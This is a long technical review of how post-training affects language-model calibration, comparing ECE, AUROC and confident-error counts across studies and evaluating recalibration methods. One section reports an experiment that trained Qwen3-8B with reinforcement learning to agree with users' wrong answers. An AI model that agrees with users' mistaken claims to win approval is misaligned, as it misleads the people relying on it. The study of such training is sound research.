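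OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training improved the model's factuality but worsened its calibration on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. A model can answer more questions correctly and still become less calibrated if its confidence rises faster than its accuracy.

Calibration also varied widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answers to medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time. The comparison is between two different models, so it can't show what tuning did to either.

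In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) compared the base and chat versions of an open model, Llama 2 70B, and found the same loss of calibration. They then tested whether tuned models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words or numbers. Several of the models were closed and did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of the most common answer as the share of ten samples that agreed with it.

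Stated confidence was often better calibrated than this sampled probability. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 for the sampled probability and 0.024 for the stated one. On *TruthfulQA*, its ECE was 0.445 for the sampled probability and 0.198 for stated confidence when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each.

But better calibration did not always come with better discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes when the least confident answers are dropped, summarized as an area under a curve (higher is better). On trivia questions, Llama 2 70B's chat version had a lower ECE for stated confidence than for sampled probability (0.071 versus 0.151), but also a lower area (0.793 versus 0.865). Claude 1 showed the same pattern. The area isn't a pure measure of discrimination because it also depends on accuracy, which can differ between prompts.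 Still, the sampled probabilities of these tuned models seem to have contained information about correctness that their stated confidence did not.

### Tuning and the chat template

A tuned model normally receives questions in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. A base model usually receives plain text. Comparing the two can therefore mix the effect of tuning with that of the layout.

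To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each of their six model pairs on MMLU in three conditions: the base model with plain text, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its chat template.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
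| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 63% → 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74% → 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 68% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49% → 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73% → 74% |

Average ECE rises from 0.062 before tuning to 0.193 after tuning with plain text, and to 0.220 with the template. So about five-sixths of the total increase comes from the tuned weights. The template adds the rest, perhaps partly because these models are more confident in an answer that the prompt presents as their own.

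Lower accuracy can't explain the increase, because accuracy rose in all six pairs. The increase varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE roughly doubled, while Gemma 3 4B's grew almost sevenfold.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE computed over all four options. By that method, a model that put all its probability on one letter and was right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.21. If the calculation counted only the chosen letter, the ECE would be 0.42, which is almost exactly Gemma 3 4B's figure in the table. So the table probably reports errors on chosen answers, and Gemma 3 4B was close to certain of every answer it gave.

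An overconfident model's scores can still be useful if right answers score higher than wrong ones. AUROC would measure this, but the comparison reports only accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score got worse in every pair, but it depends on both calibration and discrimination, so overconfidence alone could explain the change.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models for their confidence, measuring it in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a percentage, and a phrase such as "somewhat high". When prompted with its template, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base version by all three methods.

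The stated percentages also had a higher ECE than the letter probabilities in all six tuned models. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues' finding, but the tests differ. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option in turn, so three of every four answers the model judged were wrong. A model that readily accepts any answer does far worse on such a test than on one limited to its own best guesses.

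### Free-form answers grouped by meaning

Letter probabilities avoid the problem of wording, but people rarely ask a model to choose a letter. Nakkiran and colleagues tested free-form answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

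Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters did well. Many instruct models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues then compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that also went through DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, as the training losses would lead one to expect. This comparison comes much closer to isolating preference tuning than comparing a base model with a finished chat model does, but it covers only one lineage and one DPO recipe.

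Instruct models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school mathematics problems but overconfident on harder competition problems. Base models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that the base models' most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right but often led by a small margin. For example, if 28 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers, confidence is 56% even though the most common answer is correct.

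### Confident errors on factual questions

If a system accepts any answer above some confidence cutoff, the mistakes that matter most are wrong answers scored above the cutoff, and average calibration error can hide them. Huang and colleagues counted these mistakes directly. They tested five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model answered with its most likely token at every step, and the confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

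They then counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. The base models gave between 38 and 104 each, while the tuned models gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. String matching can mistake an unusual but valid name for an error, so two annotators checked 500 of these confident errors. They confirmed that 493 were wrong, including the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

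A large increase in confident errors does not mean that confidence has stopped being evidence, because confident right answers may have increased too. The evidence ratio, here the share of right answers that pass the cutoff divided by the share of wrong ones that do, takes both into account. For Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues' counts give:

| Mistral-7B | Right answers | Right answers at 0.95 or above | Wrong answers | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above | Evidence ratio |
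|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11,634 | 2,378 (20.4%) | 10,622 | 97 (0.9%) | 22 |
| Tuned | 9,258 | 4,133 (44.6%) | 12,971 | 1,366 (10.5%) | 4 |

Before tuning, a confidence of 0.95 or above raised the chance that an answer was right from 52% to 96%. After tuning, it raised the chance from 42% to 75%. High confidence became a much weaker sign of correctness, but it was still useful.

The same calculation for the other pairs gives a similar result:

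| Model | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above, base → tuned | Chance of being right at 0.95 or above, base → tuned | Evidence ratio, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 44 → 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 30 → 10 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 22 → 9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 25 → 4 |

Some of this weakening comes from applying the same cutoff to both versions. In the base version of Mistral-7B, 11% of all answers had a confidence of at least 0.95, compared with 25% in the tuned version, so the cutoff was less selective after tuning. A confidence below 0.95 also became stronger evidence of an error, because its evidence ratio moved further below 1, from 0.80 before tuning to 0.62 after.

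A rough estimate can separate the effect of the looser standard from a real loss of discrimination. If the scores of right and wrong answers, on some suitable scale, both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the counts for Mistral-7B would imply an AUROC of about 0.86 before tuning and 0.79 after it. That would be a real loss, but a much less dramatic one than a fall from 22 to 4. The assumption may well be wrong, and a stricter cutoff helped only a little. When Huang and colleagues dropped the least confident fifth of the tuned model's answers above 0.95, accuracy among the rest rose from 75% to 78%.

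### Problems with the comparison

The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate. This is surprising, since tuning improved accuracy on MMLU in all of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' pairs. Recalling a name is a different task from choosing among four options, but the base and tuned models also got different prompts. The base models saw two worked examples before each question, while the tuned models were told to reply with only the name.

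The evidence ratio doesn't depend directly on accuracy, because it treats right and wrong answers separately. Lost accuracy could still affect it by changing which questions count as wrong. Tuned Mistral-7B gave 2,349 more wrong answers than its base version, which is more than its 1,366 confident errors. If the base model had answered many of the questions behind those confident errors correctly, the problem would be partly that tuning, or the prompt, had turned right answers into wrong ones, and less that the model had become sure of things it never knew.

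The paper's tables are also inconsistent with one another. In a breakdown by question collection, tuning raises Mistral-7B's accuracy from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Confident errors in that breakdown total 63 before tuning and 1,630 after, and the evidence ratio falls from about 167 to about 6. In both sets of counts, the signal is much weaker after tuning but does not vanish, though the exact size of the drop is not reliable.

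Huang and colleagues also tested the tuned models without their chat templates, and concluded that the weights account for most of the problem. Their counts support this less clearly than Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures do:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

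Even without the template, the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But of the extra errors they made with the template, only about half also appeared without it in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3 8B and a seventh in Llama 3 8B. The plain prompt for the tuned models also left out the worked examples that the base models saw, which may have led to longer or looser answers. Such answers rarely average a probability of 0.95 per token. The tuned weights clearly matter in both studies, but how much of the effect is due to them depends on the task and the prompt.

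### What each training stage adds

To separate preference tuning from the rest of post-training, Huang and colleagues also tested the checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All four checkpoints gave answers of about three tokens, so answer length should have little effect on the comparison.

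| Checkpoint | Right at 0.95 or above, share of all questions | Wrong at 0.95 or above, share of all questions | Number of confident errors | Chance of being right at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 63 | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 258 | 92% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 621 | 88% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 852 | 87% |

DPO added 363 confident errors, more than any other stage but less than half of the total increase of 789. Supervised fine-tuning added 195, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards added 231. Each stage added many more confident right answers than wrong ones, but the odds that an answer above the cutoff was right fell from about 23 to 1 in the base model to 8 to 1 after DPO and 6 to 1 after the final stage.

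The increase after supervised fine-tuning seems to conflict with the result from Nakkiran and colleagues, whose fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B stayed fairly well calibrated. The two studies used different models and different measures of confidence. Both results are also consistent with the theory, because log loss favors calibrated probabilities on text like the training data, and example answers to instructions may not be much like trivia questions.

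Confident errors still went up in the last stage, even though it rewards right answers rather than preferred ones. To see why this can happen, suppose a model's knowledge gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. If the model samples answers in those proportions, it is right $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60% of the time. A reward for being right therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still wrong on 40% of such questions.

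Tian and colleagues point out that RLHF has the same tendency, except that it favours the most preferred answer. Biased raters can make the resulting overconfidence worse, but it can arise without them. Standard tests also encourage overconfidence, because most of them score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note.

Now add a second question to the example, one where the model's best answer has a 95% chance of being right. If training pushes the likelihood of the top answer close to 1 on both questions, the likelihoods no longer show which answer is more likely to be right. In real models, early stopping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model keep training from going that far. This could explain why Tülu 3's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, but less well than before.

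Huang and colleagues also followed a Mistral-7B lineage from base model to supervised fine-tuning to DPO, but answer length confounds the comparison. With a cutoff of 0.95, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall probably reflects answer length rather than greater caution. The fine-tuned model answered in sentences of around ten tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" or "official" often have probabilities well below 0.95, which lowers the average. With a cutoff of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341. The fiftyfold rise from 13 to 655 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of DPO.

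To avoid this, they measured the spread of probability over the first token alone. Its entropy fell from 3.1 in the base model to 2.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.7 after DPO. This removes the effect of length, but when a model answers in sentences, the first token may just be "The". The model can give "The" a high probability and still spread its probability widely over the names that could follow. Tülu 3's short answers make a cleaner test, and its first-token entropy fell more gradually, from 3.6 to 2.8, then 2.2, then 1.9.

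### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

Checkpoints can isolate a stage of training, but each stage rewards many things at once. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to isolate the reward for agreeing with the user. He trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on prompts that contained a wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for contradicting it and got 0.2 for hedging, with up to half a point more for confident language. He trained a control version with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

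On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. The difference between the starting model and the model trained to agree was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so the results did not show the "collapse" in the title. The experiment was large enough to detect an increase as big as 0.13, the average that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for tuned weights, because that would have put ECE far outside the starting model's 95% interval of 0.075 to 0.126.

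This is weak evidence that rewarding approval is harmless. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but also says it was already tuned to follow instructions, so much of the usual damage may have happened before the experiment. The training lasted only 750 steps, and before it began, the model already corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts. The test also used ordinary exam questions. A model could learn to agree with mistaken users and still give sensible probabilities when no user has expressed an opinion.

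## Attempts to restore calibration

An overconfident model may still rank right answers above wrong ones, in which case only the scale of its probabilities needs correcting. Some methods rescale the probabilities without changing the model. Others retrain the model, which could also improve the ranking.

### Temperature scaling

The usual way to rescale is temperature scaling, the fix that largely worked on Anthropic's early tuned models. It became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and replaces the probability $p_i$ of each option with

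$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Developers fit the temperature $T$ on questions with known answers, typically by minimizing log loss.

Suppose a model answers 200 two-option questions. On 100 of them its confidence is 0.99 and it gets 91 right. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.90 and it gets 75 right. With two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. The new confidences are about 0.91 and 0.75, which match the model's accuracy on each set.

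| | Confidence before | Confidence at temperature 2 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 questions | 0.99 | 0.91 | 91 |
| Other 100 questions | 0.90 | 0.75 | 75 |

ECE falls from 0.115 to almost 0, but AUROC stays at 0.64 because the scores of 0.99 and 0.90 become 0.91 and 0.75, which leaves them in the same order. The same goes for any rescaling that keeps scores in order. If it repairs calibration and the repaired scores still differ from one another, then the ranking information had survived tuning. If the repaired scores are all the same, like the flat score in the first section, the repair doesn't show that any ranking information survived.

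With three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the higher top probability. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.55, 0.45 and 0. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.53, so the second question now has the higher one. The top option within each question stays the same, so temperature scaling never changes accuracy, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out.

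A tuned model's confidence can still separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, even when the differences are too small to show at three decimal places. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) sorted Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to yes-or-no reading questions into ten equal groups by confidence. Average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the groups, yet accuracy rose from 65% in the lowest of those nine to almost 100% in the highest.

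A temperature fitted on one set of questions may not suit another. If the model in the example were given harder questions and got only 60% right at a confidence of 0.90, it would need a temperature of about 5.4. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, regard this as a significant drawback of the method for general-purpose models. Tests by Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, suggest that how well a temperature works on new questions varies a lot between models. They fitted temperatures on a mix of three question sets and applied them to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. ECE fell by 74% for Vicuna-7B but by only 12% for Olmo 2 7B.

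### Fine-tuning on correct answers

Xiao and colleagues attribute overconfidence to preference collapse, where the tuned model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one by more than the raters did, as in the earlier example where a 55% majority led to a probability of 0.92. They argue that this exaggeration spreads to multiple-choice questions, so the model settles on one letter whether or not it is right. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no preferences, also added confident errors in Tülu 3.

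Xiao and colleagues argue that whether a model can regain its calibration without losing accuracy depends on how accurate it is. They define a threshold, the highest accuracy that any model can reach with an expected calibration error of zero. If the threshold is 60%, a model that is right 55% of the time is "calibratable", because it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model that is right 65% of the time is "non-calibratable", because, by definition, no perfectly calibrated model can exceed 60%.

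The threshold is less strict than it sounds. A model that is right 65% of the time could keep all its answers and give each one a confidence of 0.65. Its ECE would be zero, but the constant score would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Any real threshold must therefore depend on what a given network and training method can reach, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where it lies.

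One remedy for calibratable models is to fine-tune them on questions paired with the letter of the correct answer. This requires labels (one study used 3,000), but it trains the model on log loss again, which rewards probabilities that match how often the answers are correct.

| Model | ECE, familiar sets: before | With temperature | Fine-tuned | ECE, ARC-Challenge: before | With temperature | Fine-tuned |
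|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning lowered ECE in every case, including on the unfamiliar science questions, and accuracy rose at least slightly. On the science questions, however, fine-tuning clearly beat temperature scaling for only two of the four models. When Xiao and colleagues checked the probabilities of all four letters instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling did better than fine-tuning on the familiar sets for all four models.

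The paper's main results don't include AUROC, so the gain could come only from rescaling the model's confidence, not from better separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A low ECE also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a side experiment, training a model only to reduce its calibration error brought ECE almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

Xie and colleagues did measure ranking. Their main result is that AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning of the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning used labelled examples from the same seven benchmarks as the test. They also trained the released model on the same data with DPO and with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt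 against one another.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Compared with the released model, GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The abstract's claim that they "degraded confidence reliability" better fits the comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which gave better results than either. Most of DPO's drop in AUROC comes from grade-school mathematics, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629 and only 6% of the answers were wrong. The average over the other six benchmarks barely changed (0.812 before and 0.811 after). This version of DPO also used no raters; the preferred response was always correct, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia,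 an empty string. The experiment therefore shows little about how training on human approval affects confidence.

The gain from supervised fine-tuning is better supported. AUROC rose on all seven benchmarks, which rescaling alone would not produce. However, Xie and colleagues did not test unfamiliar tasks, and for mathematics and trivia their score is the probability of "Yes" when the model judges whether its own answer is correct, not the likelihood of the answer itself. The training data also included labelled examples of such judgments. Accuracy depended on the source of the training answers. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with the mathematics benchmark cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

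Jin and colleagues try to make recalibration carry over to new tasks by building the temperature into training. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own temperature and additive shift. Training has two levels. The lower level fits the model to labelled questions with log loss, given the current temperatures and shifts. The upper level adjusts the temperatures and shifts to maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which needs no labels.

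*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* proves that an ordinary fitted temperature also maximizes entropy, but under a constraint computed from the correct answers. Jin and colleagues drop that constraint at the upper level, where the objective keeps favouring more spread-out probabilities even after confidence matches accuracy, so the log loss at the lower level has to limit the spread. They report good calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the clearest advantage outside the training domain. Using separate temperatures for separate tokens can change how answers are ranked, for better or worse, and lower calibration error alone doesn't show whether the ranking improved.

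### Changing preference training itself

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a calibration term to the DPO loss, so that the model learns preferences and calibration together. For each token, let $c$ be the model's confidence in its top choice and $z$ an estimate of the chance that this choice is correct. The estimate depends on how far the probability of the correct token is above or below that of its strongest rival. The added term is

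$$z(1-c) + (1-z)c$$

The term is an upper bound on calibration error, but minimizing it can favour overconfidence. If $z$ is 0.7, the term equals 0.42 at the calibrated confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1. For rejected responses, Parikh and colleagues reverse the target, which lowers confidence where the model favours the rejected tokens. That reversal may explain why the method helps in practice.

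On Qwen3 4B, the method modestly lowered ECE relative to plain DPO on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.08 when the model trained on the task itself and by 0.01 to 0.10 when it trained on MMLU instead. ECE still ranged from 0.15 to 0.31. Much of this error was there before DPO. When the model trained on the task itself, ECE was already 0.22 to 0.28 after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO changed it by about 0.02 at most. When the model trained on MMLU, ECE was 0.17 to 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO raised it by up to 0.06.

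The method needs a correct answer for every training question as well as preference pairs. Parikh and colleagues give no AUROC in their main results, but another test bears on ranking. They had the models write eight candidate answers and kept the one with the highest confidence. With the calibration term, this was 1 to 9 percentage points more accurate than a single answer on each of the five tasks. With plain DPO, it was no better on any task and up to 7 points worse. The models sampled the candidates randomly but produced the single answers by always taking the most likely token, so the comparison is only suggestive.

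Huang and colleagues need no correct answers, only the preference pairs. They replace the margin $u$ in the DPO loss, the difference between the two implicit rewards, with a capped version:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\min(u, M)\bigr), \qquad M = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H / \ln |V|}$$

Once a pair's margin reaches the cap $M$, the loss stops changing and the pair has no further effect on training. $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, so the cap is lower where the reference model was less sure. With $M_0$ at 3.8 and $\gamma$ at 1, it ranges from 3.8 down to 1.4. Adjusting the cap seems to matter less than having one. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, standard DPO led to 153 confident errors, a fixed cap to 142 and the best adjustable cap to 138.

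In the ten-pass stress test on Mistral-7B, the cap reduced confident errors most after eight passes, when the capped model made 1,559 and the standard DPO model made 2,409, a reduction of 35%. After a single pass, the reduction was only 2% to 11% across four starting models. The capped model's accuracy also stayed at 47.5% to 47.6% throughout, while the standard DPO model's fell to 42.9%.

The cap mostly prevents the extra damage of long training but doesn't undo earlier damage. The instruct model made 1,615 confident errors before this round of DPO and 1,480 after ten capped passes, while the base model made fewer than 100.

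Capping the margin should also test whether growing margins cause overconfidence. If they do, ECE should have held steady under the cap, because the first-token margin grew only from 3.60 to 3.77. ECE was 0.363 after ten passes, but the paper reports two values for what appears to be the same model after one pass, 0.279 in one table and 0.362 in another. If 0.279 is correct, calibration got much worse with almost no margin growth, which would count against the theory, whereas 0.362 would mean that ECE was almost unchanged, as the theory predicts.

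The cap seems to improve ranking where it matters most, among high-confidence answers. For answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the AUROC was 0.564 after standard DPO and 0.714 with the cap. The training pairs came from general conversations and the test questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, so this gain did not depend on training on similar questions.

### Rewarding agreement among right answers

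Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, apply the idea of calibration over meanings to reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question eight times. Every answer earns a reward for being right, plus a second reward that depends on $\hat p$, the share of the other seven answers that mean the same thing:

$$Q\,\hat p + (1-Q)(1-\hat p)$$

Here $Q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so agreeing with the other answers raises a right answer's reward and lowers a wrong answer's. Suppose five of the eight answers are right. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven and gets a reward of 0.57. Each wrong answer gets 0.71 if all three are the same and 1 if they all differ. The second reward therefore encourages wrong answers to differ from each other, which makes them less likely to outrank the right answer, as in the experiments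 with very small models described earlier.

The second reward can't work alone, because eight different wrong answers would earn the maximum. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on it without the reward for being right, accuracy fell to about 3%.

They trained with both rewards on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested on three question sets that the training had not included. The confidence score came from semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers over different meanings. Averaged over the three unfamiliar sets, both calibration and ranking improved:

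| Model | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.132 → 0.111 | 0.762 → 0.808 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.244 → 0.109 | 0.770 → 0.848 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.182 → 0.141 | 0.733 → 0.783 |

This is the best evidence so far that retraining can improve ranking on new tasks. Averaged over all four question sets, the combined reward raised Llama's AUROC from 0.747 to 0.834, while training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.767. The method requires a reference answer for every training question and a judge, here another language model, to decide which answers mean the same. Replacing that judge with a simple measure of word overlap hardly changed ECE but lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.06.

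The improved score, though, gives each question a single value, not each answer a likelihood, so it can't be used to choose between two answers to the same question. Yu and colleagues also tried a score that weights the sampled answers by their length-normalized likelihood. Llama's average AUROC with that score rose by a similar amount, from 0.744 to 0.838.

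## Whether more probable answers are more often right

Most people use a released model without retraining it or rescaling its probabilities. They can still rely on its likelihoods if it tends to assign higher likelihoods to right answers than to wrong ones.

### Fifteen chat models on multiple-choice questions

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) tested 15 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and WinoGrande (working out which of two things a sentence refers to). They told each model to reply with a letter and recorded the probability of the letter it chose.

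Most of the models were badly overconfident, with probabilities above 0.95 on sets of answers of which only 60% were right. But right answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.569 |
| Falcon 40B | 43.8% | 0.593 |
| Yi 6B | 53.0% | 0.666 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 0.642 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1% | 0.693 |
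| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.727 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 0.756 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.638 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 |

Each figure averages ten results, from five benchmarks with two prompt phrasings each. Outside the older Falcon and Llama 2 families, the AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in 107 of 110 results.

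More accurate models discriminated better between right and wrong answers, with a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy had almost no correlation with calibration error (−0.07). Plaut and colleagues therefore expect discrimination, but not calibration, to improve as chat models become more capable.

Some of the 0.81 would arise even if every model were equally good at separating what it knows from what it guesses. Suppose a model gives high probabilities to the answers it knows and low ones to its guesses among four letters. If it gets 30% of the questions right, it knows only about 7% of the answers. Most of its right answers are then lucky guesses, which no score could separate from unlucky ones, so its AUROC is 0.61. If it gets 85% right, it knows 80% of the answers and its AUROC is 0.97.

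The trend also depends on the weakest and strongest models. Among the eight with accuracies between 56% and 71%, the correlation is −0.30, though eight models are too few for the minus sign to mean much. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, yet their AUROCs were 0.597 and 0.756. Something besides accuracy must affect AUROC, perhaps the details of each model's training.

Probabilities that only moderately separate right answers from wrong ones can still be useful. Plaut and colleagues had the models abstain when an answer's probability fell below a cutoff, which they chose using only 20 questions with known answers. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 2.5 to 27.9. GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes, improved only from 59.9 to 61.4. Llama 3 8B went from −24.4 to 10.3, but abstaining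 on every question would have raised its score to 0.

### Four levels of comparison

In these tests each model gave one short answer per question. Zenn and Geiping studied longer responses and sampled many per question. They used seven base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. The six benchmarks covered competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), general exam questions (MMLU), medical exams (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following explicit instructions (IFEval), using up to 500 prompts from each.

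The prompts for the mathematics and exam questions asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the log-probability covers the whole written solution. Plaut and colleagues instead measured the probability of a single letter.

Zenn and Geiping also compared eight decoding methods, which are ways of producing a response from the model's probabilities:

- Low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling choose one token at a time. Low-temperature sampling makes improbable tokens rarer, and the other three exclude them.
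- Beam search and best-of-N look for the most probable complete response. Beam search extends several partial responses in parallel, while best-of-N samples N complete responses and keeps the most probable one.
- Scalable power sampling and power-SMC approximate drawing whole responses with probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

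Low-temperature sampling favors a likely next token even when it can lead only to unlikely continuations, while power sampling takes the rest of the response into account.

They then looked for a link between log-probability and correctness at four levels:

| Level | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | The question | Mostly positive, more consistently in post-trained models |
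| Within a method | One setting of the decoding method | No consistent link |
| Across methods | The decoding method | No consistent link |
| Within a question | The sampled response | Centered on zero, except on MATH500 |

Within a dataset, more probable responses were usually more accurate, and the choice of decoding method made little difference. The link was strongest on MATH500 for both base and post-trained models. On IFEval, it was consistently negative for base models but slightly positive for post-trained ones.

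To compute these correlations, Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses into ten equal bins by log-probability and correlated the bins' average log-probability with their accuracy. This measures how regular the trend is, but not how large. For example, if the bins' average log-probabilities are evenly spaced and accuracy rises by one percentage point per bin, from 55% in the lowest to 64% in the highest, the binned correlation is 1 but the AUROC is only 0.53. Zenn and Geiping also computed rank correlations on the individual responses, which showed the same pattern across datasets but were less extreme. The positive sign of the correlation is therefore better supported than the near-perfect value they report for one model on MATH500.

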